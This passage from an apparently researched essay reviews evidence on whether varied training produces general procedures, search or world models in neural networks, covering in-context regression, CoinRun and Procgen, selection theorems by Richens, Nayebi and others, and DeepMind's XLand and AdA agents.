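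It remains unclear whether every network has such a limit. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller networks for four times as long as usual, and the threshold did not move. But Wurgaft and colleagues found that their networks kept moving slowly towards memorising even with many tasks, and argue that the earlier claim that networks move steadily towards the general procedure was wrong. Carroll and colleagues considered several reasons why networks with many tasks stay general, including too little training and too little capacity, but couldn't settle on one.

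Larger networks can be more prone to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, and in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, adding layers to a small network raised the number of tasks needed before a general procedure appeared. A penalty on large parameter values lowered this threshold but also made predictions worse. Avoiding repeated training examples wouldn't prevent memorising either, since the networks in these experiments almost never saw the same example twice and still memorised the tasks the examples came from.

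### Differences between tasks

Training on a large number of similar tasks doesn't guarantee a general procedure. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treated each regression task as a point on a sphere, drew the training tasks from a round patch of it, and tested the networks on tasks from the opposite side. The networks failed until the patch extended about 120 degrees from its centre, where 180 would cover the whole sphere. This threshold stayed nearly the same when tasks had more weights. Below it, the networks had learned a solution that worked only for the part of the sphere they were trained on.

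How much the tasks have in common also matters. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) proves an upper limit on a transformer's error on new tasks. This limit falls as the number of training tasks grows, but it falls more slowly when the tasks can differ in more independent ways. This is close to the distinction between counting tasks and counting skills. A family of tasks can be endless and still vary in only a few ways, as in the regression experiments, where eight numbers specify any task. The proof covers many kinds of tasks and gives only a worst case, which may be why it suggests a much steeper rise in the number of tasks needed than the doubling that Raventós and colleagues observed.

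Developers of language models can count training environments more easily than tasks. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared two ways of training an eight-billion-parameter model to program. One used 25,000 real problems from programming contests, and the other used 20,000 artificial problems from four environments, each with its own kind of exercise. The second model did better on mathematics tests, which neither had trained for. Because one set of problems was real and the other artificial, the number of environments may explain only part of the improvement.

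### Game levels

A system trained by reinforcement learning chooses actions, so its general procedure could in principle be a search. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a game called CoinRun to measure how many levels an agent must train on before it copes with new ones. In each software-generated level, the character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and monsters to earn a reward by collecting a coin at the far right. With 100 training levels, agents solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. The researchers also generated random mazes in which the agent could see only nearby squares.

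| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels solved | CoinRun, new levels solved | Mazes, training mazes solved | Mazes, new mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 68.1% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.4% |

These results come from the larger of two network designs. The smaller network solved 78% of new CoinRun levels after training on 4,000, compared with 96% for the larger one. In the regression experiments, by contrast, larger networks tended to memorise more. The two findings are compatible, because a network needs some capacity to carry out a general procedure at all, and only capacity beyond that makes memorising easier. The smaller network seems to have had too little capacity for the general procedure, since it solved only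 90% of new levels even with an unlimited supply to train on.

A year later the same group tested agents on 16 games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. When agents instead played one fixed sequence of levels, they became competent at the first several but had learned almost nothing about the game in general, and they did very badly once the researchers shuffled the order and added new levels.

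Training on more levels could even improve play on the training levels. In a harder version of CoinRun, the average score on training levels fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with about 410,000. Cobbe and colleagues think that the agents learned skills on easy levels that they could use on hard ones. Because skills carry over between levels, 10,000 levels of one game count as far fewer than 10,000 tasks in the training-budget model.

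Since these experiments, DeepMind has compared much larger pools of tasks in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested different kinds of task variety separately. Its agents move around a grid, pick up objects and combine them to make a goal object. An agent sees which object it has to make but not the recipe. Tasks could differ in the layout of the grid, the objects in the recipe, or the recipe's structure, meaning which steps depend on which. The rules for what two objects make when combined never changed.

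With enough variety in layout, objects or structure, agents began a new set of tasks at nearly the success rate they had reached on the old set. With variety in structure, training on the new set also improved performance on the old one. Seth and colleagues point out that an agent can reuse an order of steps in a new layout or with new objects, but has to learn a different order for each structure.

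The agents then kept learning through ten sets of tasks in a row. Agents with 16 layouts and 16 structures per set improved from a 69% success rate on the first set to 94% on the last. Agents with 256 of each reached 79% on the third set and only 81% on the last, but their success on the first set rose from 77% to 93% even though they had stopped practising it. They kept getting better at what all the sets had in common but made little progress on what was particular to each new one. Larger networks, transformers and three methods designed for continual learning did not prevent this. In the regression experiments, models could gradually lose a general procedure if they trained too much on the same tasks. These agents kept theirs but had trouble adding specialised knowledge to it.

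### Whether any of these procedures is a search

Like the experiments with balls and urns, the others that train networks to predict or classify support the move to a general procedure but don't test whether that procedure is a search. They also show that the move may not last. Ridge regression is an estimator that takes in data and returns a prediction, without considering actions or pursuing a goal. It is closely related to the least-squares formula that Oliver Sourbut used to question johnswentworth's definition of search. Even if one counts it as search because it can fit any set of data, it searches for weights, not a plan. The procedure for predicting symbols counts what came next, and the one for images learns to attach labels.

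An agent's success on new levels of a game doesn't show how it chooses its actions. In CoinRun, the agent can see the obstacles ahead and could react to each as it comes. The coin is always at the far right in the original game, so an agent that pursues coins and one that just heads right would score equally well. Later researchers moved the coin to tell the two apart.

Search is more useful in the recipe game. An agent that has learned which objects combine could work backwards from the goal object to a recipe it has never made. But an agent could also succeed by learning many partial recipes and a habit of stringing them together. Seth and colleagues measured how often agents succeeded and how accurately they predicted their rewards, but neither measure distinguishes between these two methods.

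Even if an agent did plan, the world model it planned with might consist of memorised parts. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) describes how a network can store a separate model of each training environment and use recent observations only to recognise which one it is in. The regression networks used the same method when they were trained on few tasks.

Vendrov thought search might do better than heuristics in random mazes. But Cobbe and colleagues generated theirs with Kruskal's algorithm, which normally produces mazes without loops. An agent could eventually solve such a maze by following one wall, though in the largest ones it could reach the 500-move limit first. An agent that solves 99% of new mazes might be planning routes through the parts it has seen, or it might have learned to follow walls.

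## What success on many goals forces an agent to represent

An agent that only follows walls can get out of many mazes, but it can't fetch a key from one corner and then open a door in another. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of such multi-step goals must have learned what its actions lead to. The proof makes no assumptions about how the agent works inside or how developers trained it.

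### The theorem

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions, which rules out environments with irreversible changes, such as a kitchen where eggs can break.

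A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is its depth, n. Each sub-goal specifies a state to reach or an action to take, whether immediately, on the next step or at any later time. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either follow a fixed series of steps to repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent receives its goal as an input.

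Since chance affects the outcome, the theorem compares the agent with the best possible one. An agent with a failure rate of d succeeds at least 1 − d times as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth n. If d is 0.1 and the best possible agent succeeds at a goal 80% of the time, this agent succeeds at least 72% of the time.

Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues show how to estimate P from the agent's choices alone, and prove that the estimate is wrong by at most

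√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

| Probability (P) | Failure rate (d) | Depth (n) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 201 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 201 | 0.158 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,801 | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 201 | 0.010 |

Going from depth 51 to depth 201 makes n − 1 four times as large, which halves the error. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have accurate knowledge if it maintains that rate on deep enough goals. Rare events are an exception. In the last row the error can be as large as the probability itself, so the agent might treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible.

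### How either-or goals reveal what an agent expects

Suppose the maintenance robot has a reset button that restarts a stopped machine with probability 0.6. The robot can achieve its goal in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then press the button ten times, with at most k presses restarting the machine, or it can raise its right arm and do the same with more than k restarts. In both cases, it must return to the stopped machine before each press. The arm it raises first commits it to one of the two alternatives.

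When k is 1, more than one restart is almost certain, so a good robot raises its right arm. When k is 5, the right arm is still the better choice, with a 63% chance of success. When k is 6, that chance drops to 38%, so the best robot switches to its left arm. An observer who tries each value of k can infer from the switch that the button works about six times in ten, without examining the robot's internals.

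A less competent robot can choose the worse alternative, but only when the two chances are close enough for its failure rate to allow it. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch when k is 5, 6 or 7, which would put the estimate between about 0.5 and 0.7. More attempts narrow this range, because the share of restarts in a long series is usually close to P. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for the press and one for its result, and the first movement adds one more. A goal with ten attempts therefore has a depth of 21, and depths of 51 and 201 allow 25 and 100 attempts.

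A second theorem covers agents whose goals are all immediate, so they must reach the right state with their next action. Even if such an agent performs perfectly, an observer learns nothing about any single probability from its choices. A robot that has to restart the machine at once needs to know that the reset button is its best option, but not how often the button works. Its choices show at most how it ranks its actions, and an observer can never rule out that all the actions have identical effects and the robot was choosing arbitrarily among them.

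This result also shows that a large number of tasks isn't enough to force an agent to learn a model that predicts several steps ahead. In an environment with 20 states, any set of states can be the goal for the agent's next move, which gives about a million goals. An agent could master all of them with learned reactions alone.

### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random moves and were then given either-or goals. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Increasing the depth to 600 only reduced the error for the most experienced agents to 0.031, presumably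 because the agents' own knowledge now limited the accuracy.

All the agents failed completely on some goals, which gave them a failure rate of 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked because they did well on average. However, each agent was built around an explicit world model, which it used to choose its actions. The procedure had access only to those choices, so the test shows that it can recover an existing model from behaviour, but not whether an agent without a built-in model would acquire one through training.

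### Average performance and hidden states

In a 2021 essay, johnswentworth proposed looking for "selection theorems", results that derive what a system must contain from how well it performs. The best-known older result of this kind is the good regulator theorem of 1970, whose slogan is that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller doesn't choose at random. A controller that takes the same action in every state would meet that condition.

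Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves selection theorems for agents that do well on average and may choose at random. The proofs treat an either-or goal as a bet. If one side wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent picks the other side with probability w, its failure rate on that bet is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Suppose one side wins 90% of the time, so that m is 0.4. An agent that picks the wrong side one time in ten succeeds 82% of the time instead of 90%, a failure rate of about 9% relative to the best possible success rate. If one side wins 52% of the time, an agent that always picks the wrong side has a failure rate of less than 8%. An agent with a low average failure rate therefore can't often be wrong about lopsided bets, but it can often be wrong about bets that are close to a coin flip.

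A bound based on the average failure rate also allows an agent to be completely ignorant of some transitions. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the error shrinks towards zero as goals get deeper, but Nayebi's bound keeps a term that depends on the average failure rate at any depth. An agent with an average failure rate of 2% could be wrong in every bet about one in fifty transitions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) also assumes that general agents don't do equally well on everything, and it derives a separate bound for each transition from goals that isolate it. An agent with uneven abilities may therefore model some parts of its environment accurately and others poorly.

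Nayebi also considers agents that can't see the full state of their environment, such as a robot that hears whether a machine is running but can't look inside. Each bet now concerns a fixed series of actions and a set of possible observations. Before the actions run, the agent bets on whether its observations will fall in that set. If the average failure rate is 2%, and one side is at least 75% likely to win in half of all bets, the agent can pick the less likely side in at most 6% of that half.

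This comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the bets require predictions and the agent doesn't choose actions. The theorem adds a measure of how much predictive knowledge a given level of performance guarantees. Even perfect betting may reveal only which outcome is more likely. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments in which a hidden feature has different probabilities, say 0.6 and 0.9, yet the best bets are always the same. To find the actual probability, one can offer the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning. Ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances are enough to measure it to within 0.05 if the agent always takes the better option.

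### What "informational modularity" means

An agent that can't see everything also needs memory. If two histories end in the same observation but require opposite bets, an agent whose memory is identical after both will bet the same way each time and do badly on at least one. Nayebi proves a bound on how often this can happen, then applies it to tasks that fall into separate blocks. The resulting corollary, which Nayebi calls "informational modularity", is much weaker than its name suggests. It does not establish the rival account's claim that the system has a separate part for each kind of task.

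Consider a household robot that cooks and does laundry. Its cooking bets depend on whether the stove is on, and its laundry bets on whether the washing machine has finished. Pick a pair of histories and a cooking bet at random. The corollary limits how often the robot's memory will be the same after both histories even though they call for opposite bets, each at least 75% likely to win. If s is the share of all bets that concern cooking, the limit is

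2 × average failure rate / (0.67 × s)

If the average failure rate is 2% and cooking makes up half of the bets, the formula gives a limit of 12%. If the robot also irons, and ironing makes up 1% of the bets, the formula gives 600%. That is no limit, so the robot could forget everything it needs for ironing.

The robot's memory must therefore preserve the distinctions that matter for common blocks, but the corollary doesn't require it to store them separately. The robot could use two memory cells, one for the stove and one for the washing machine. It could also use a single cell with four values, one for each combination, or a complete recording of everything that has happened. The proof applies the general memory theorem to one block at a time and adjusts for how common the block is, but it doesn't show that the memory has separate parts.

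Nayebi's result about similarity between agents leads to the same conclusion. If two agents keep exactly the distinctions that their bets require, their memories must be identical except for relabelling. But relabelling can turn two cells with two values each into one cell with four, so the result applies equally to neatly divided memories and tangled ones. Nayebi's suggestion that modular specialisation should emerge across different designs of AI system may be right, but it doesn't follow from this corollary, which fits a single general procedure as well as it fits a collection of skills.

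Sometimes the right bet also depends on lasting conditions, such as whether there is a power cut. Nayebi proves that the agent's memory must then track those conditions, and compares the variables that track them to the functional side of emotion. These variables need not be goals, since a robot can keep track of a power cut without trying to end it.

### Several environments

The first theorem concerns many goals in one environment, but coping with changes to the environment can require more knowledge. Suppose a lamp and a heater always come on together. An agent with many goals in that house can plan well without knowing which one switches on the other, but the difference matters if someone removes the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude from an earlier theorem that adapting to enough changes of this kind requires knowledge of causes that an agent doesn't need to pursue many goals in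 a fixed environment.

An agent may also have to find out which environment it is in. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove that if two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories at that point. For example, suppose that later rewards count as much as earlier ones, any good agent is certain to reach that point, a wrong action there lowers the score by 0.5 points, and the agent comes within 0.05 points of the best possible score in each environment. An observer could then identify the environment from the agent's memory at least 90% of the time.

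An environment called ForkWorld illustrates this. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. The up and down controls work normally in one version and are swapped in the other, and the agent isn't told which version it is in. An agent without memory succeeded 19% of the time, although always using the same control at the fork would have succeeded 50% of the time. Agents with memory succeeded between 75% and 88% of the time, and a memoryless agent that was told the version always succeeded.

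A simple classifier using the agents' internal states could not identify the version when the agents first reached the fork, because the corridor gives no clue. When agents with memory returned after trying an arm, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time. This supports the idea behind the theorem, but ForkWorld can't meet the theorem's exact conditions. The theorem compares the agent with one that turns the right way at once, and no agent can reliably do that before testing the controls.

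Yamin and colleagues also prove that one can decode from an agent's memory where each action leads, provided the memory is good enough to predict success on goals about the next step. In ForkWorld, a decoder using one successful agent's memory was wrong about the next position at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common position. For the agent without memory, both error rates were 28%.

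The best of the agents with memory could remember only the last few steps. That is enough to follow a simple rule of pressing one control and, if it leads the wrong way, pressing the other. This rule requires memory and some information about what the controls do, but not a search.

### Knowledge without search

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the state of their environment. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between the two alternatives always does at least half as well as the best possible agent. The error bound is also looser. At depth 201, with P at 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, it is about 0.079 instead of 0.053.

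The theorem still holds when states are hidden because its goals require little skill. With no time limit, a blindfolded robot that wanders at random will eventually press the reset button as many times as the goal requires. Only its first move takes judgement, because that move commits it to one alternative. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if slowness were penalised. The goals also refer to the true state of the environment, so the robot can achieve one without knowing that it has. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always observed the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities.

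Cifuentes also proves that goals with two alternatives are enough, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. In the original proof, every order of successes and failures is a separate alternative, and 50 successes in 100 attempts can come in about 10²⁹ orders. The new goals are simpler to state but can be almost impossible to achieve. If P is 0.5, the chance of 100 successes in a row is about one in 10³⁰, so an agent that learned only from its own rewards would hardly ever find out whether it had chosen well. The theorem describes what an agent with this ability would have to know, but it doesn't show that training would produce the ability.

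Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A book that lists the best first road to take from any town to any other contains no map and does no planning, but a reader could reconstruct much of the road network from it. Similarly, the theorem applies to a system that has stored a reaction to every goal in every situation. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that people use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can be seen as containing one implicitly. The theorems guarantee a model in this weak sense, as information that an outsider could extract.

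No real system could store such a book for every goal, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A real system would have to compute its choices from something more compact. A world model is an obvious candidate, since 2,000 probabilities fully describe an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. This supports the second step of the argument, in which a general procedure replaces task-specific rules.

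But the procedure doesn't have to be a search. For the either-or goals in the original proof, the agent only needs a formula that adds up the chances of getting each number of successes from 0 to k and checks whether the total is more than one half. For goals that list states to visit in order, an agent could learn one skill for reaching each of the 20 states, and those skills would cover all of the roughly ten trillion possible lists of ten states. For an either-or goal, the agent would also have to compare the options, but it wouldn't have to come up with them because the options are given in the goal.

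Time limits and permanent mistakes would make planning more useful, because an agent could no longer wander until it succeeded. Some trained networks appear to plan, but the evidence comes from examining their internals, not from these theorems.

The theorems also leave open whether an agent has a standing goal, since all the goals in them are supplied. Richens and colleagues compare their procedure with planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their own procedure derives a world model from a policy and a goal, so it can't be used to discover what the goal is. An agent could satisfy every one of these theorems whether it did nothing until someone gave it a goal or pursued a goal of its own whenever it had no task.

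## Agents trained by reinforcement on generated games

DeepMind has trained agents of roughly the kind these theorems describe. Each receives a goal and has to reach it in an environment it may never have seen. The first dates from 2021, and its successor, AdA, from 2023. Developers have since mostly built general agents from language models, which are first trained on a vast amount of human writing full of goals and plans. DeepMind's agents learned only by playing generated games for reward, so they are a cleaner test of what varied training does by itself.

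### How XLand combines tasks

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional environment in which software generates the tasks. Each task specifies a world, a goal for every player, and how the other players behave.

A world is a walled area with floors at different heights and ramps between them. It contains cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. An area of nine by nine tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. Players see the world in first person, can carry objects, and each have one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds. The other removes an object or a player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting point.

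Goals consist of simple relations, such as being near or on something, holding it or seeing it, and their negations. These can be joined with "and" and "or" to make larger goals. For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. Hide and seek needs only one relation per player. The seeker has to see the hider, and the hider has to avoid being seen. A player scores a point on every step in which its goal holds, over 900 steps (two minutes of play). About 200 relations are available, which allows more than 10¹⁸ goals made of three alternatives with three relations each.

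The same goal can require different behaviour in different tasks. Suppose a player has to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere. In an open room, the player should walk to the nearer one. If the only sphere in view is on a higher floor, the player may need another object to get there. If an opponent runs off with the purple sphere, the player should go for the yellow one.

The agent receives its own goal in coded form, but not the other players' goals or its own reward. The learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network, while the agent has to judge from what it sees whether it has met its goal. Stooke and colleagues also designed the network to handle goals with several options. It estimates how much reward each option would bring, and switches its attention to an option if that estimate is higher than its estimate for the whole goal.

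### Selecting the training tasks

An agent learns little from most randomly chosen tasks because, at its current skill, they are either too hard for it to earn any reward or so easy that it has nothing left to learn. Stooke and colleagues therefore tried each proposed task ten times with the agent and ten times with a control that acted at random. They used the task for training only if the control did badly and the agent usually beat it but seldom scored very high. For example, the thresholds might require the control to average less than 5 points and the agent to beat it by 2 points in all ten attempts without ever scoring above 450.

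The thresholds also changed during training. The researchers trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds, and replaced agents that fell behind with altered copies of better ones. As the agents improved, they met stronger opponents, more competitive games and goals that required more changes to the world, although nobody had planned this progression.

Training ran through five generations. Each new generation first learned from the previous generation's best agent, which also joined the pool of other players. In the first two generations, an agent earned reward for meeting its goal, then for undoing it, then for meeting it again. This encouraged it to experiment, whereas under the ordinary reward an agent that can't see its score risks losing points whenever it moves something. After two generations, the best agent earned some reward in 91% of the test tasks but did badly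 at many of them. The last three generations trained on the ordinary reward.

According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation had played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, which made 3.4 million different tasks. The best agent earned reward in 95% of 11,746 held-out tasks. The rest, such as making an unwilling opponent hold an object, were impossible even for a person. This is a low bar, because the agent needed to earn reward in only one of a task's 900 steps. By a stricter measure, the agent reached at least 82% of a benchmark score on 90% of the test games. The researchers estimated that benchmark from their best trained players.

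Stooke and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. Without adaptive selection of tasks, the agent's score at the 10th percentile, which reflects the games it was worst at, fell by about 65%. Training separate agents instead of a population that copied its best members lowered the score by about 20%, and replacing the built-in handling of goals as well lowered it by about another 30%. In a test of early training, agents with the full method earned reward in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. Agents with neither adaptive selection nor the reward for undoing goals learned nothing useful.

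All these agents could draw on the same enormous space of tasks, so variety alone was not enough. In the training-budget model of Hubinger and colleagues, each of the N tasks puts pressure on the system, but an XLand task on which the agent never earns reward puts none on it. N should therefore count only the tasks that the agent can partly do at the time, and that number depends on the selection method as well as the environment. The comparison measured how well the agents played, so it doesn't show that better selection made them more likely to plan.

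### Planning or trial and error

The researchers also made 42 test tasks by hand, including some that their software could not have generated. They describe the agent's behaviour on several of these tasks in detail, and much of it could be either purposeful or a habit that happened to work.

In one task, the agent could put a black pyramid on an orange floor or next to a yellow sphere, among other options. At first it could see the pyramid and the floor but no yellow sphere, and its estimate was higher for the floor. When a yellow sphere came into view a few seconds later, the estimate for that option jumped, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere. Stooke and colleagues think this hints at intentional decisions. The agent compared alternatives, which a specialised heuristic doesn't do. However, the goal listed the alternatives, and the designers had built the comparison into the network.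 The agent had to learn only the estimates, which can be learned reactions to what is in view.

Another task put a purple pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation that never arose in training. The agent walked around the raised block and began to throw objects about. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent froze it in place, its estimate of future reward rose sharply, and it walked up the slab to the pyramid. Stooke and colleagues say the agent might have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or that the throwing might be a general habit of moving things around when it is uncertain what to do.

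The agent's use of the slab looks more purposeful than the throwing that put it there, but a tilted slab resembles the ramps the agent had climbed throughout training, so it may have recognised a ramp without planning to make one. Its failures also suggest that it hadn't planned the ramp. It never succeeded at tasks that required several ramps. If random throwing produced a usable ramp in one episode out of five, it would produce two in only about one out of 25, whereas an agent that knew how to build one ramp should often manage a second. In another task, the agent had to build a ramp across a chasm but fell in and couldn't get out, whereas every place in the training worlds had an exit.

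In the cube puzzle, a black cube and a yellow cube each had to be near a purple one but not near each other. The solution is to put them in a line with purple in the middle. The agent brought all three together, looked at them, moved them around and looked again. It repeated this until, after about 50 seconds, it happened on an arrangement that met the goal. It then stopped, although it couldn't see that it was earning reward.

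An agent that planned the arrangement would not have needed most of that minute. Stooke and colleagues suggest that such experimenting could be a general fallback when the agent can't solve a problem by understanding it. Recognising the solution was the impressive part. The researchers could tell from the network's activity, with at least 80% accuracy, whether the agent's goal was currently met. They had also trained part of the network to identify which of the relations in the goal held, so the agent's ability to recognise a solution didn't come from varied tasks alone.

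Another test gives reason to doubt that the agent reasoned from its goal. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, players scored by holding a sphere that the opponent's sphere didn't beat. Against an opponent that always went for the yellow sphere, the agent learned to steal it and keep it away. It never deliberately picked up the purple sphere, which beat yellow and would have scored at once. DeepMind concedes that the agent's intentions are hard to determine and that the behaviour often looks accidental, but says it occurs consistently. Consistent behaviour could come equally from a plan or a well-practised habit.

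### AdA and hidden rules

The XLand agent had to succeed at a new task on its first attempt. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes AdA, the Adaptive Agent, which gets several attempts and has to learn from them. Its version of XLand adds rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The designers could hide some or all of the rules from the agent. A typical training task required a chain of one to four rules and included dead ends, which used up objects the agent needed.

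During training, AdA had one to six trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after every trial, but AdA kept its memory of the earlier ones. Unlike the XLand agent, it received the reward from its last step as input. Any improvement from one trial to the next on a test task was in-context learning, as in the regression experiments.

One held-out task asked for a black cube in a world that had none. One hidden rule created a black cube, and another destroyed the objects needed to make it. With only one or two trials, AdA tried out combinations and either made the cube or destroyed the objects it needed. With more trials, it went to the right objects more directly, and by the eighth it did nearly as well as a version with extra training on the test tasks. Additional trials improved AdA's score on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks.

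DeepMind also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 handmade tasks. The people first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the kinds of rules. For each test task, a person had a set number of trials, from one to eight, and never repeated the task. People and AdA improved at similar rates as the number of trials rose. Comparing their absolute scores is less reliable because the people reported a lag in the controls. AdA solved a construction task that people couldn't, probably because the task required precise movements. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there were also tasks neither could solve.

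People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, but AdA couldn't. The player had to bring two objects together, but touching or lifting either one destroyed it. The solution was to push them with a third object. Tasks that need such a tool are extremely rare in XLand. AdA failed even after a human took control for the first trial and showed it the solution. Perhaps AdA couldn't search for a new way to move things, or perhaps it could search but didn't know what happens when one object pushes another. In either case, its general ability did not extend to a simple idea that training had rarely rewarded.

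Demonstrations did help AdA with tasks closer to its training. When a solution used one or two rules, the agent often triggered the right ones immediately after seeing them once. With three or more, it tended to remember only some of them and went back to experimenting.

AdA acts without tree search, the method chess programs use to look ahead through possible moves. At each step, its network takes in the latest observation and its memory and produces a probability for every action. During training, an additional part of the network learned to predict rewards and AdA's own choices four steps ahead, about half a second of play. Training therefore encouraged some short-range prediction, but AdA has no component that explicitly generates and compares plans. It might still plan within the network, but its scores can't show whether it does.

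### More tasks and larger networks

The AdA researchers compared training on a pool of 200 million tasks with training on 25 billion, whereas Stooke and colleagues didn't vary the number of tasks. Agents trained on the larger pool did better on held-out tasks, especially the harder ones. The advantage was greater for the larger of two networks, which suggests that large networks are more prone to overfit a small pool. More tasks still helped even though 200 million is already thousands of times higher than the thresholds in the regression experiments.

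However, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* counts every pairing of a world and a game as a separate task. The agents in this comparison trained for 25 billion steps. They played each selected task 30 times, and each trial lasted at least 75 steps, so each task took at least 2,250 steps. An agent can therefore have practised at most about 11 million tasks, less than 6% of the smaller pool. The agents can't have run out of new tasks in either pool, but they met the same worlds and games much more often in the smaller one.

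| Pool | Worlds | Games | Most practice tasks per world, on average | Most practice tasks per game, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million tasks | 4,000 | 50,000 | 2,800 | 220 |
| 25 billion tasks | 50,000 | 500,000 | 220 | 22 |

The larger pool therefore probably helped because it contained more worlds and games, not because it allowed more ways to pair them. An agent can learn its way around a world it has seen 2,800 times, even if the game is different every time. Counting pairings therefore overstates how varied the training is, as counting dishes instead of skills does in the kitchen example.

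Another experiment varied the kind of task while keeping the number of tasks similar. One group of agents played 50,000 games across 4,000 worlds, and another played 50,000 games in an empty room with 5,000 starting arrangements. In the empty room, networks with more than 42 million parameters in their main part did worse than smaller ones. With varied worlds, performance kept improving with size up to at least 75 million parameters. The two groups had learned from different earlier agents, so terrain may not be the only cause of the difference.

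With the full pool of 25 billion tasks, larger networks did better across the range DeepMind tried, from 6 million to 265 million parameters. The improvement was greatest when the agents had many trials, so size helped them learn from experience more than it helped on a first attempt. But when both trained from scratch, the largest network did much worse than one less than a tenth its size. It overtook the smaller network only when it began by learning from an already trained agent.

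Task selection also mattered for AdA, and two methods clearly beat choosing tasks at random. One resembled the filter in the original XLand. The other, which worked better, kept an archive of the tasks on which the agent's reward predictions were least accurate, and returned to them until those predictions were no longer unusually inaccurate.

### Later environments

DeepMind didn't release the original XLand, so other researchers have built open environments that vary tasks in different ways. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) kept the goal the same and varied almost everything else. It generated tens of millions of two-dimensional scenes from shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. The agent always had to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping the green shape away from red ones. Depending on the scene, that could mean driving a car, walking on jointed legs, grasping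 an object or playing pinball.

They chose training scenes by multiplying the agent's success rate by its failure rate. A scene the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one it always or never solves scores zero. An archive method worked well for AdA, but an earlier version of that method did no better than random selection here. Adaptive selection methods therefore don't all work in every setting.

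After five billion steps of training on small scenes, the agent could solve most of the small handmade levels in the test set. It solved fewer of the medium ones, and progress on large ones was slow and uneven. It could also steer unfamiliar bodies towards a target, though less well with randomly generated bodies than with ones the researchers had designed.

Varied training sometimes succeeded where training on the test level itself failed. In a level called Car-Ramp, a car has to back away from the target to build up enough speed to jump a gap, which reduces its reward at first. An agent trained only on this level for a billion steps never reached the target. The general agent, which had never seen the level, succeeded about 5% of the time, and a little extra training made it reliable. Matthews and colleagues stress that this was exceptional, happening on only two of the 74 handmade levels.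 The general agent is more likely to have learned movements in other scenes that occasionally worked here than to have foreseen the jump, which should have produced a higher success rate. The extra training would then have reinforced those movements.

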